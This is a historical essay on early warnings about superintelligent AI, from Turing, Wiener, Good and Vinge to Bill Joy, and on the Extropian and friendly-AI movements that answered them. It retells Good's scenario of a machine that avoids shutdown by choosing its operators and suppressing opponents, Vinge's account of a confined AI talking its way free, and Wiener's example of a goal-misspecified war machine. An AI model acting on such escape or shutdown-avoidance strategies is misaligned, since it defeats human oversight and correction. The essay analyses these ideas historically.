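# Early scientific warnings about advanced AI and how the friendly-AI movement answered them

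## Who were the people who warned, and who were the people who answered?

Since the early 1950s, well-known scientists have warned that machines more intelligent than people might take control of human affairs or end the human species. The mathematician Alan Turing raised the possibility in 1951. Over the next four decades, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the statistician I. J. Good, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave similar warnings. Around 2000, the software engineer Bill Joy and the physicist Stephen Hawking brought the worry to a mass audience. About then, a small circle of futurists, many of whom knew each other from an email list, worked out a reply. They agreed that the machines would be dangerous, but thought it hopeless to ask the world not to build them, so they proposed designing them to be benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who had taught himself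 the subject, named such a machine "Friendly AI", and the people who took up the task with him make up the friendly-AI movement.

### The vocabulary

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who joined the discussion in the 1990s, defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't meet this definition, because it cannot run a laboratory or persuade a hostile committee. Good's older term was "ultraintelligent machine".

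Good expected a machine better than people at all intellectual work to set off an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, he reasoned in 1965 (the passage appears in organism.earth's collection of his quotations), so such a machine would also be better at designing machines. Suppose the first one takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor needs six months for the next design, the one after that needs three, and since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, any number of generations fits inside two years. This assumes each improvement is no harder to find than the last. If the difficulty also doubles at every step, each generation takes a year and there is no explosion. Much of the later disagreement is about which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

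Vinge used the word Singularity for the point at which intelligence greater than ours makes the future unpredictable to us. In the magazine *Omni* in 1983, he wrote that a science-fiction writer like himself who sets a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. People disagreed about how unpredictable the future would be. Hal Finney, a programmer, suggested in a message collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that we might be like ants to such minds and still foresee a few things about them, as ants can about us. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later used "Singularity" for a period of very fast technical change, which is a different claim because fast change can still be predictable.

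Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short predictions, Bostrom described both an abrupt takeoff, over in weeks or hours, and a gradual one with several centres of power. People call the abrupt kind "hard" or "fast" and the gradual kind "soft" or "slow". A legislature could respond to a takeoff that lasted ten years, but one that lasted a weekend would be over before the legislature could act.

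An existential risk, again in Bostrom's sense, is one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Under the second half of this definition, a machine that kept everyone alive and comfortable in permanent confinement would count as an existential catastrophe.

### From scattered professors to a movement

The first scientists to warn about advanced AI had no organisation, and fewer than ten of them matter to this history. They had careers in other things and mostly raised the danger in passing. *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves, traces the idea back further, to Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might replace people as the dominant agents on Earth. The scientists differed more in what they wanted from the machines than in what they feared. I. J. Good wrote that human survival depended on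 building an ultraintelligent machine early. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, worried in 1984 that people would find it hard to state their true desires to a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec, as pedrochaves summarises him, granted that AI could be an existential risk but thought society should probably accept that risk in order to deal with other threats.

Organised efforts began with nanotechnology. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things atom by atom. That same year he and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology and work toward its safe use (Bostrom, *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, 2005). AI was a side interest at Foresight, but the friendly-AI people would follow its pattern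 of a small nonprofit whose founders expect a powerful technology, think it dangerous, and try to make its arrival safe instead of campaigning against it. The two circles also overlapped. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his AI-building plan in time for a Foresight gathering.

The Extropians were louder. They were transhumanists, who believe humanity should use technology to go beyond its biological limits, and they took their name from "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. Max More, a British philosophy graduate who had moved to California, produced the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* with a friend in 1988. More (2001) recalled in *Re: Re-crafting the extropian image* that they photocopied fifty copies and gave them to whoever would take them. An email list followed in 1991. *The Subculture*, an account of the group, dates the Extropy Institute to 1990,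 while Bostrom's history dates it to 1992. Regular conferences began in 1994, and Minsky gave the keynote at the second, in 1995.

The number of Extropians depends on what one counts. The community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred in its early years, according to *The Subculture*. The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). The email archive in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) originally contained about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. A reporter for The Observer (1995) visited the Extropians in a crowded apartment in Culver City and found programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish neuroscience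 student Anders Sandberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were all on the list. Not all of these people were Extropians in the strict sense. Bostrom remembers the list as a hangout for some who liked the ideas "but who were not necessarily joiners", which probably describes some of the better-known people associated with the group.

AI was one of many items on the Extropian agenda. In *Extropy Institute information*, More (1997) listed it alongside extending life, augmenting intelligence, improving rational thinking and moving off the planet. The Extropians' politics were more distinctive. Goertzel, a critic, wrote that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. This was his impression and he had no survey to support it, though More also attacked "centralized, coercive governance" in his own brochure. These politics are relevant to what came later because a ban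 on a technology needs enforcement, and the people who would answer the call for a ban had spent ten years on a mailing list where enforcement was unpopular.

Transhumanists disagreed about advanced AI. Moravec, whom Goertzel calls an Extropian hero, told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and seemed untroubled by this. Max More imagined an improved humanity overflowing with benevolence. Goertzel thought this contradiction was both Extropianism's central weakness and a main source of its energy. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others expected no very sudden change from AI.

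The singularitarians were the Extropians who expected the Singularity and wanted to hasten it. Another Extropian, Mark Plus, had coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. In April 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, turned it into a name for activists when he announced a restricted email list. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* that its members were interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He had heard complaints that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many bad posts. So he screened applicants, hoping for internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He admitted that the movement had more brains than money and that he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest. He also barred discussion of whether a future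 was desirable in principle and, with minor exceptions, of philosophy, ethics and morality, which is surprising given what he later became known for.

Discussions on that list led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins), according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its discussion forum was SL4, an email list that had opened that February. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" one, for people who did not want to go over the basics again. The community was small, and SL4's operators told visitors to its chat room to expect a dozen or more people at any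 hour.

The institute was tiny as well. In 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that it still needed an executive director and some "extremely bright programmers", and it cancelled the programming language it had been developing for its AI. An executive director came in 2004, and in the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. Timelines also records the purpose the institute gave on its tax forms, which shows how its aims for AI changed. Until 2006 the purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 the institute also meant to foster a wider research community, and from 2010 to improve humanity's chances of surviving its own technology. In 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the purpose was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and building such an intelligence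 was only something it might do "as necessary". Goertzel was its director of research from 2007 to 2010 while leading an AI project of his own, so the movement and its rivals overlapped.

LessWrong, the last of the groups, grew out of trouble with recruitment. Yudkowsky had wanted to write a book on rationality to attract those programmers, and from 2006 he wrote much of the material as posts on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. In February 2009 he used the posts to start LessWrong, a community site about clear thinking. The institute called the site a key venue for recruitment and, as quoted in Timelines, reported that many of its visiting fellows had first found the institute there. LessWrong soon had about a thousand times the traffic of SL4, which was nearly inactive by then. Many readers came to read about rationality and only later encountered the argument about AI.

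### Same diagnosis, different remedies

A warning consists of a diagnosis, which explains what goes wrong, and a remedy, which proposes what to do about it. One diagnosis is that machines improve themselves beyond our understanding and then pursue something we do not want. People in this history proposed to stop the research, slow it down, merge humans with the machines, give the machines benevolent goals, or accept being replaced. They often agreed on the diagnosis but disagreed about the remedy. In 2000 and 2001, Joy and Yudkowsky both took the threat of superintelligence seriously, but Joy wanted relinquishment, meaning that scientists should give up technologies that are too dangerous to develop, while Yudkowsky wanted to get the design right.

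An argument against a remedy does not refute the diagnosis. Showing that no government could enforce a worldwide ban, for example, does not show that the machines will be safe. Every remedy except acceptance also depends on a factual assumption. A ban works only if every capable country and company obeys it. Merging works only if good connections between brains and computers arrive before superintelligence does. Benevolent design works only if somebody solves the problem in time and the machine that matters is built on the solution. Moravec's position, acceptance, did not depend on an invention succeeding or a treaty holding, so the dispute with him was about ethics.

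The words "optimist" and "pessimist" cause similar trouble, since they can refer to the odds of disaster, to whether anyone can prevent it, or to whether being replaced by machines would be bad. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 percent if nobody works on prevention and 10 percent if people do, while another puts it at 10 percent either way. Once the work is under way, both will say 10 percent, and a survey would group them together even though the first thinks the work is the most important thing in the world and the second thinks it is useless. Moravec is hard to classify for a different reason, because he was surer than almost anyone that machines would displace us and was cheerful about it. Yudkowsky came to fear the danger soon after 2000 but still believed that good design could avert it, and he lost that belief only much later.

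Some of the original company are still arguing. In January 2026 Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported an online debate about the future of AI between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute. These are the main episodes between Turing's warning and that reunion:

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing suggests that thinking machines may take control |
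| 1960 | Wiener warns of machines that pursue purposes we did not intend |
| 1965 | Good describes the intelligence explosion |
| 1993 | Vinge predicts superhuman intelligence within thirty years |
| 2000 | Joy calls for relinquishment; the Singularity Institute opens |
| 2000–2003 | Yudkowsky turns from hastening AI to fearing it |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*; Hawking warns that computers could take over |
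| 2005 | Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate how fast a takeoff would be |
| 2009–2016 | AI researchers respond to the warnings, some with alarm and some with scorn |
| 2026 | Former Extropians debate AI again, with evidence to hand on many of the early predictions |

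## What did Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge warn of, and who disagreed?

Samuel Butler raised the idea that machines might supplant people in 1863, almost ninety years before Alan Turing took it up in 1951. Butler wanted people to destroy every machine of every sort. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the Singularity Institute at the time, begins a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) with Butler and ends it with Vernor Vinge in 1993. Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good come in between, and each had a different reason to worry.

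### Was Turing joking?

Turing gave two radio talks on the subject in 1951. In one, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing 1951), for a BBC discussion programme in Manchester, he asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He said such machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 satire about a country that has outlawed its machines.

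Some readers take Turing's mention of the satire *Erewhon* as a sign that he was being ironic. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, makes this case and presents him as a voice of sanity who was making fun of alarmists. It adds that he called the prospect of machines superseding us "remote", and that in 1952 he said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed his test for thinking.

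Turing's own words don't support the claim that he was joking very well. In his talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said the danger was "remote but not astronomically remote", and that it was certainly something that could give us anxiety. He had just joked that pigs or rats might supersede us too, but he was drawing a contrast. He thought nobody expected trouble from the pigs for several million years, whereas the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand. The Oxford article combines the pigs with Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, which Turing mentioned in a different talk, and this makes his remarks look more like a comic routine than they were. Citing Butler doesn't show that somebody is joking, either. Turing listed Butler's chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*, and Wiener later cited Butler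 in *Science* in all seriousness.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing's hundred years was an estimate of when a machine would stand a chance in the game with no questions barred. He could think that was a century away and still mean his warning seriously.

The ironic reading has some merit, though. Turing was having fun, mostly at the expense of intellectuals. He said they would fear for their jobs but would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Denis Williams, a mathematician who knew him at Cambridge, recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Turing probably believed the forecast and also enjoyed how much it annoyed people.

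In both passages, Turing explained why machines would become cleverer than us, but not what motive they would have for taking control. He didn't ask anyone to do anything about it, either. He did mention that we might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though we would still feel humbled. Wiener, Good and Vinge all came to doubt, for different reasons, that we could rely on this kind of control.

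### Wiener on purposes and speed

Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he began by arguing against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

His counterexample was the checkers program at IBM. A simple program of this kind gives numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to work out from its past games which weights would have corresponded best to winning, then plays on with those. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. Nobody had chosen the final weights, and he concluded that these machines escape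 from the "completely effective control" of their makers.

That kind of ability becomes dangerous when people give the machine a badly stated purpose. Wiener's main example was a machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It can't learn from real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity, and weapons change so fast that the lessons would be out of date. So it has to learn from war games, which need a rule for who wins. Suppose the rule gives a point for every enemy missile destroyed and nothing for cities at home. A plan that destroys 90 missiles and saves every city scores 90, while a plan that destroys 100 missiles and loses every city scores 100, so a machine that is working correctly picks the second. (The numbers are illustrative, not Wiener's.) Wiener wrote that the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while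 sacrificing every interest we have at heart, even national survival.

Wiener also used stories about magic, because the magic in them carries out requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, cannot stop it, and is close to drowning when the master comes home. Wiener pointed out that if the boy had had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might have drowned before finding it.

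Speed matters in that remark because we state most of our purposes badly and rely on noticing and correcting the mistakes. The harm that builds up before we do is roughly the machine's rate of work multiplied by the time we need to notice and act. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. At 100,000 bottles a day, that is about 18 million bottles. If the factory works a thousand times faster and the owner notices no sooner, the surplus is a thousand times larger.

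Wiener thought that even with a working off switch, we might not know when to use it until too late. He compared us to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. He granted that people might in principle understand any machine they built, sooner or later. But that would help little if they understood it only after it had finished its task.

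Wiener's remedy was to be quite sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it", but he didn't say how. He also thought that people wanted machines to be both completely intelligent and completely subservient, as slaveholders had wanted slaves to be, and that the two were incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their duller Roman masters. This is the weakest argument in the article. A Greek slave had interests of his own before anyone bought him, but Wiener's first prominent critic would deny that a machine could have any.

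By 1964 Wiener was stressing human laziness more than machine cunning. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". If machines did end up smarter than us, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination. He still worried about the war game, and wanted systems that would tell people when *not* to push the button.

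The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, whether society should halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano answered that this would be like trying to stop a river from flowing to the sea, and that it was more sensible to build dams and control the flow. Wiener partly agreed. He said that nobody could take back the knowledge of how to build computers, but that people had restrained advances before, and having a new weapon doesn't oblige anyone to use it immediately.

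### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, rejected Wiener's account of what such programs showed. He published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main argument. A machine "is not a genie", Samuel wrote. It has no will, and apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he argued, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

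Much of Samuel's argument is right. Nothing supernatural happens inside a computer, and we can trace what it does back to what people did. A checkers program's weights come from its record of games and from a procedure that a person wrote for adjusting them. Anyone who expects a computer to develop a grudge against its makers needs to explain where the grudge would come from. Samuel's point weakens Wiener's comparison with the Greek slave, and it also exposes the gap in Turing's talks.

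Samuel's argument doesn't answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, though. The owner goes bankrupt because the machine carries out his instructions, so the harm doesn't depend on the machine having a will of its own. Samuel insisted that a machine's purposes come from people, but Wiener had already assumed this when he wrote about the purpose that we put into the machine. Wiener was asking whether people could state that purpose correctly and catch their mistakes in time, which depends on people as much as on machines. The phrase "put in" obscures the difference between supplying a procedure and knowing its results. Samuel supplied the procedure that produced the weights, but he could not have said beforehand what all the weights would be.

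Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase about subsidiary intentions. A machine told to win at checkers may derive the harmless intention to sacrifice a piece. A much more capable machine told to keep a factory running may derive the intention to stop people from shutting the factory down. Its programmer never wanted that, but it follows from the task he set and the rules he wrote. Later writers call such derived aims subgoals, and much of their worry about AI is about them.

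Good was also tired of the slogan that computers do only what their programmers tell them. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, called it a cliché of computing symposia that had "begun to wear thin" now that programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have found. The end of Samuel's argument persuades only readers who find it absurd to think of people as mechanical, and Turing and Good were both quite comfortable treating the brain as a kind of machine.

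Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, almost seventeen years after Wiener's death, he sent P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works, comments on an earlier and calmer paper of Wiener's. In them, Samuel (1981) added that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see his fears turn out to be largely unjustified.

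The same comments also partly support Wiener. Samuel explained that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he expected computers to remain far cruder than brains. Chip-making had since narrowed that gap, and engineers were promising a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. In one draft Samuel feared that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession, but he did not explain why they shouldn't have. His evidence was that computers had done a lot of good, mainly by storing and processing information. This is weak evidence against Wiener, who was worried about machines that learn, act faster than people can follow, and are hard to interrupt, because few such machines existed in 1981.

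### Good and the intelligence explosion

Good had known Turing since the war, when they broke German codes together at Bletchley Park. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes them playing chess there and talking about intelligent machines. Good first set out the intelligence explosion at length on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), after sixteen pages that are mostly about neurons. He gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With a few details from 1962, the argument goes like this:

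1. People build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought this was the main problem. Many times that money would probably buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton.
2. Once people can build a machine with ordinary adult abilities, they can probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
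4. Those machines are better designers again, and the process repeats. This is the explosion, and human intelligence falls far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 follows from the definition of the machine, but one can disagree with steps 2 and 4. Good said that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument shows only that machines would keep improving, not how fast. As the doubling example in the previous section showed, a chain of improvements does not have to accelerate. Good considered that there might be a ceiling, which would leave us with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry, but he thought this unlikely. An editor of the book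 in which his 1962 essay appeared was less sure, and added a note saying that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to solve them. The editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor one, but the objection is serious if designing the next machine is that kind of problem.

B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, objected on television in August 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a man would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but his answer, in step 2, was that nobody would stop at that level.

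In 1959 Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size, so there would be only a very short period between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He wanted more work on imitating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers, because he thought this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Muehlhauser found a similar idea about a critical threshold in the mathematician John von Neumann, who said in 1949 that machines below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while above that level the process can become explosive.

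Barrat complains that people who quote the passage often leave out the proviso about docility. The proviso is also rather odd, because we could only rely on the machine to tell us how to control it if we trusted what it said, and a machine we can trust that far is mostly under control already. Good had put the matter better in 1959, when he wrote that whether the explosion led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and so "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings". He didn't say how to do that, and Yudkowsky took up more or less that task forty years later.

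Good was unsure whether an ultraintelligent machine would help or harm humanity. The opening sentence of his 1965 paper tied human survival to building one early, and Barrat thinks he had nuclear weapons, war and pollution in mind. A few pages later Good tried to estimate the machine's value. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million or more to the world, so Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but remarked that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. In a 1962 essay he had wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, in case several of them came into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together. He guessed in that essay that the machine would arrive in 1978, and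 by 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the century.

In 1970 Good described how a machine could keep people from switching it off, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes at length. Good wrote that the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators and recommend good pay for them. It could pick older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The early steps do not look like rebellion, and a sensible manager might accept each of them. Wiener feared that people would not know when to turn the machine off, whereas in Good's scenario they know, but nobody left at the switch will do it. Good concluded that we must watch the machines' "motivation", as we should with politicians.

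In the same paper, Good called for an association to start considering the ultraintelligent machine. He argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its consequences would be enormous, whether good or bad. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but he was not very confident that they could finish the work before the machine arrived. In 1982 he noted that 2,500 years of philosophy had not settled what an ethical machine should do, and that one approach was to build the machine first and then ask it. Like his earlier docility proviso, this approach relies on the machine to cooperate.

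Good later changed his mind about the benefits of an intelligence explosion, as Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for thirty years, told Barrat. In a 1998 autobiographical sketch, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to keep the machines from taking over. The change is significant because he still expected the explosion. He had always said that the machine's value might be negative, and now he thought it would be.

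### Vinge and the prisoner

Vinge gave his warning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterward. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge thought it "intrinsically impractical" to lock the machine up and let it communicate only through a narrow channel. In his thought experiment, which Muehlhauser reproduces, you are confined to your house with limited access to the outside, and your jailers think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year for you is about 32 seconds for your jailers. If they spend an eight-hour day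 deciding whether to follow a suggestion, you have over nine hundred years to plan the next one.

Vinge's argument assumes that the keepers act on the machine's advice. A machine whose output nobody reads cannot persuade anyone to free it, but nobody would pay to build one. A writer named Cade described much the same dilemma in 1966, in a passage Muehlhauser also collected: a government that restricts what its machine may know gets bad decisions from it, but lifting the restrictions surrenders the country to the machine's judgment. Confinement may still delay an escape, or work against a machine only slightly cleverer than its keepers. Vinge's argument is strongest when the machine thinks much faster than its keepers, and he simply assumed that it would.

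Vinge did not think that anyone could prevent the Singularity. He thought the military and economic advantages of automation were so large that a country that banned such research would only ensure that someone else got there first. He hoped instead that people could amplify their own minds through better links between humans and computers, which he thought might be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. Good had expected people and machines in very close partnership to do the best intellectual work in the years before the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge thought such a partnership might itself become superhuman, with human beings still part of it.

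Amplifying human intelligence would partly answer Wiener, since a person who is the machine doesn't need to explain his purposes to it. But the outcome would then depend on which people get amplified first and what they want. Vinge saw this difficulty. He wrote that people carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

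### Why nobody organised

Muehlhauser's timeline has no entry between 1970 and 1993 for an association of the kind Good asked for. The timeline is a list of ideas, so one could be missing. But the organisations that did take up AI risk grew out of nanotechnology and a mailing list, as the previous section described, not out of the work of any of these four men.

These warnings did get publicity. The BBC put Turing's radio audience at about 100,000, and Wiener's warnings appeared in *Science* and then in a national news magazine. In October 1964 *Fortune* ran a feature by Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, which began with humanity's ancient fear that its own devices might destroy it and gave as examples the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. People had heard of the danger as a story, which may help explain what went wrong.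 Good complained in 1965 that hardly anyone made the point outside science fiction, and four of the thirteen entries in Muehlhauser's timeline lead with a play, a novelette or a novel.

The four men also differed in what they asked for. Turing asked for nothing. Wiener wanted scientists to use their imaginations and look ahead, which they could do alone. Vinge thought the singularity would happen whatever anyone did. Only Good proposed an organisation, five years after telling his readers that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine quickly.

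Within computing, Samuel, who had built one of the most famous learning programs in the world, told people for twenty years that there was no threat. The machines were also slow to arrive. Samuel observed in 1981 that the automatic factory was still not fully a reality, partly because hardly anyone in the early 1950s had understood how much even a menial factory job depends on vision. The social effect of computers that people could see coming was unemployment. The AI researcher Oliver Selfridge wrote about it in the essay after Good's in the 1962 book, and Wiener's interviewer asked about it too.

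Several of these reasons probably combined to keep people from organising, though none of this is proof. The arguments clearly did not build on one another. When a reader complained in 2012 that Muehlhauser's timeline left out the sceptics, Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993. Nobody in the discussion mentioned Samuel, whose reply to Wiener had appeared in *Science* 52 years earlier.

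## What did Bill Joy ask scientists to give up, and how did futurists reply?

Until the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy thought that sentient robots belonged in science fiction. He came to the subject by accident, in a hotel bar. He was the cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and his software had helped build the early internet, so people noticed when he changed his mind. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) argued that some kinds of research could end the human race and that scientists should give them up. The essay discusses Thoreau, Nietzsche and the Dalai Lama, but not Turing, Wiener, Good or Vinge.

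Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle at a technology conference when Ray Kurzweil came over to continue an argument. Kurzweil expected people to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before, but not from someone whose predictions he respected. Kurzweil gave him part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included a passage describing two possible futures. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until turning them off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else. On the next page, Joy learned that the author of the passage was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's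 actions criminally insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the passage.

In the future where machines make the decisions, they gain power without a rebellion, through a series of choices that each look sensible. Good's machine that recommends its own operators gains power in the same way.

### A bomb goes off only once

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as "GNR", and thought they differed from nuclear weapons mainly because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which destroys one place once, an engineered germ, a molecular machine or a robot that builds robots can make more of itself. As an illustration, something that doubled in number every hour would grow from one to about 17 million in a day. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and guarded secrets, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected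 GNR to be cheap and to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups or even one person. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, so there was no small set of government laboratories to watch.

Joy thought that by 2030 we could probably build computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months for thirty years. He had expected progress in chips to run out around 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. With that much computing power an intelligent robot seemed possible, and he saw only a small step from there to a robot species. His best reason for expecting this to go badly was that a career spent trying to make software reliable had convinced him that people overestimate their ability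 to design things.

Joy combined two separate arguments, one about weapons and one about machines succeeding humans. His points about copying and low cost apply much better to an engineered plague than to an intelligent robot. Few if any people in 2000 thought that a malicious individual would build a superintelligence alone, and people could gradually come to depend on machines without any malice or runaway copying.

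### What relinquishment would take

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He had first considered and rejected two alternatives, spreading into space and building defences. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger would probably follow those who left. As a defence, Drexler had proposed a kind of nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but Joy replied that an immune system can attack the body it is supposed to protect.

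In practice, Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as buildings. Companies would have to open up normally secret work, presumably in return for new protection for their intellectual property. Scientists and engineers would adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle when necessary, even at high personal cost. Joy admitted that these measures would reduce privacy and freedom, that people would resist them, and that checking compliance would be harder than in 1945. Instruments can detect the radioactivity from atomic tests, and military nuclear work was reasonably easy to separate from civilian work, but the same genetics laboratory might produce either a cure or a plague.

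Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States had abandoned them unilaterally because it realised that other countries and terrorists could easily copy whatever it invented, and an international convention followed in 1972. This is good evidence that a powerful country will sometimes renounce a weapon, but weaker evidence that a ban will hold, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological-weapons programme. Biological weapons were also not a consumer product, whereas Joy expected GNR to make companies a great deal of money.

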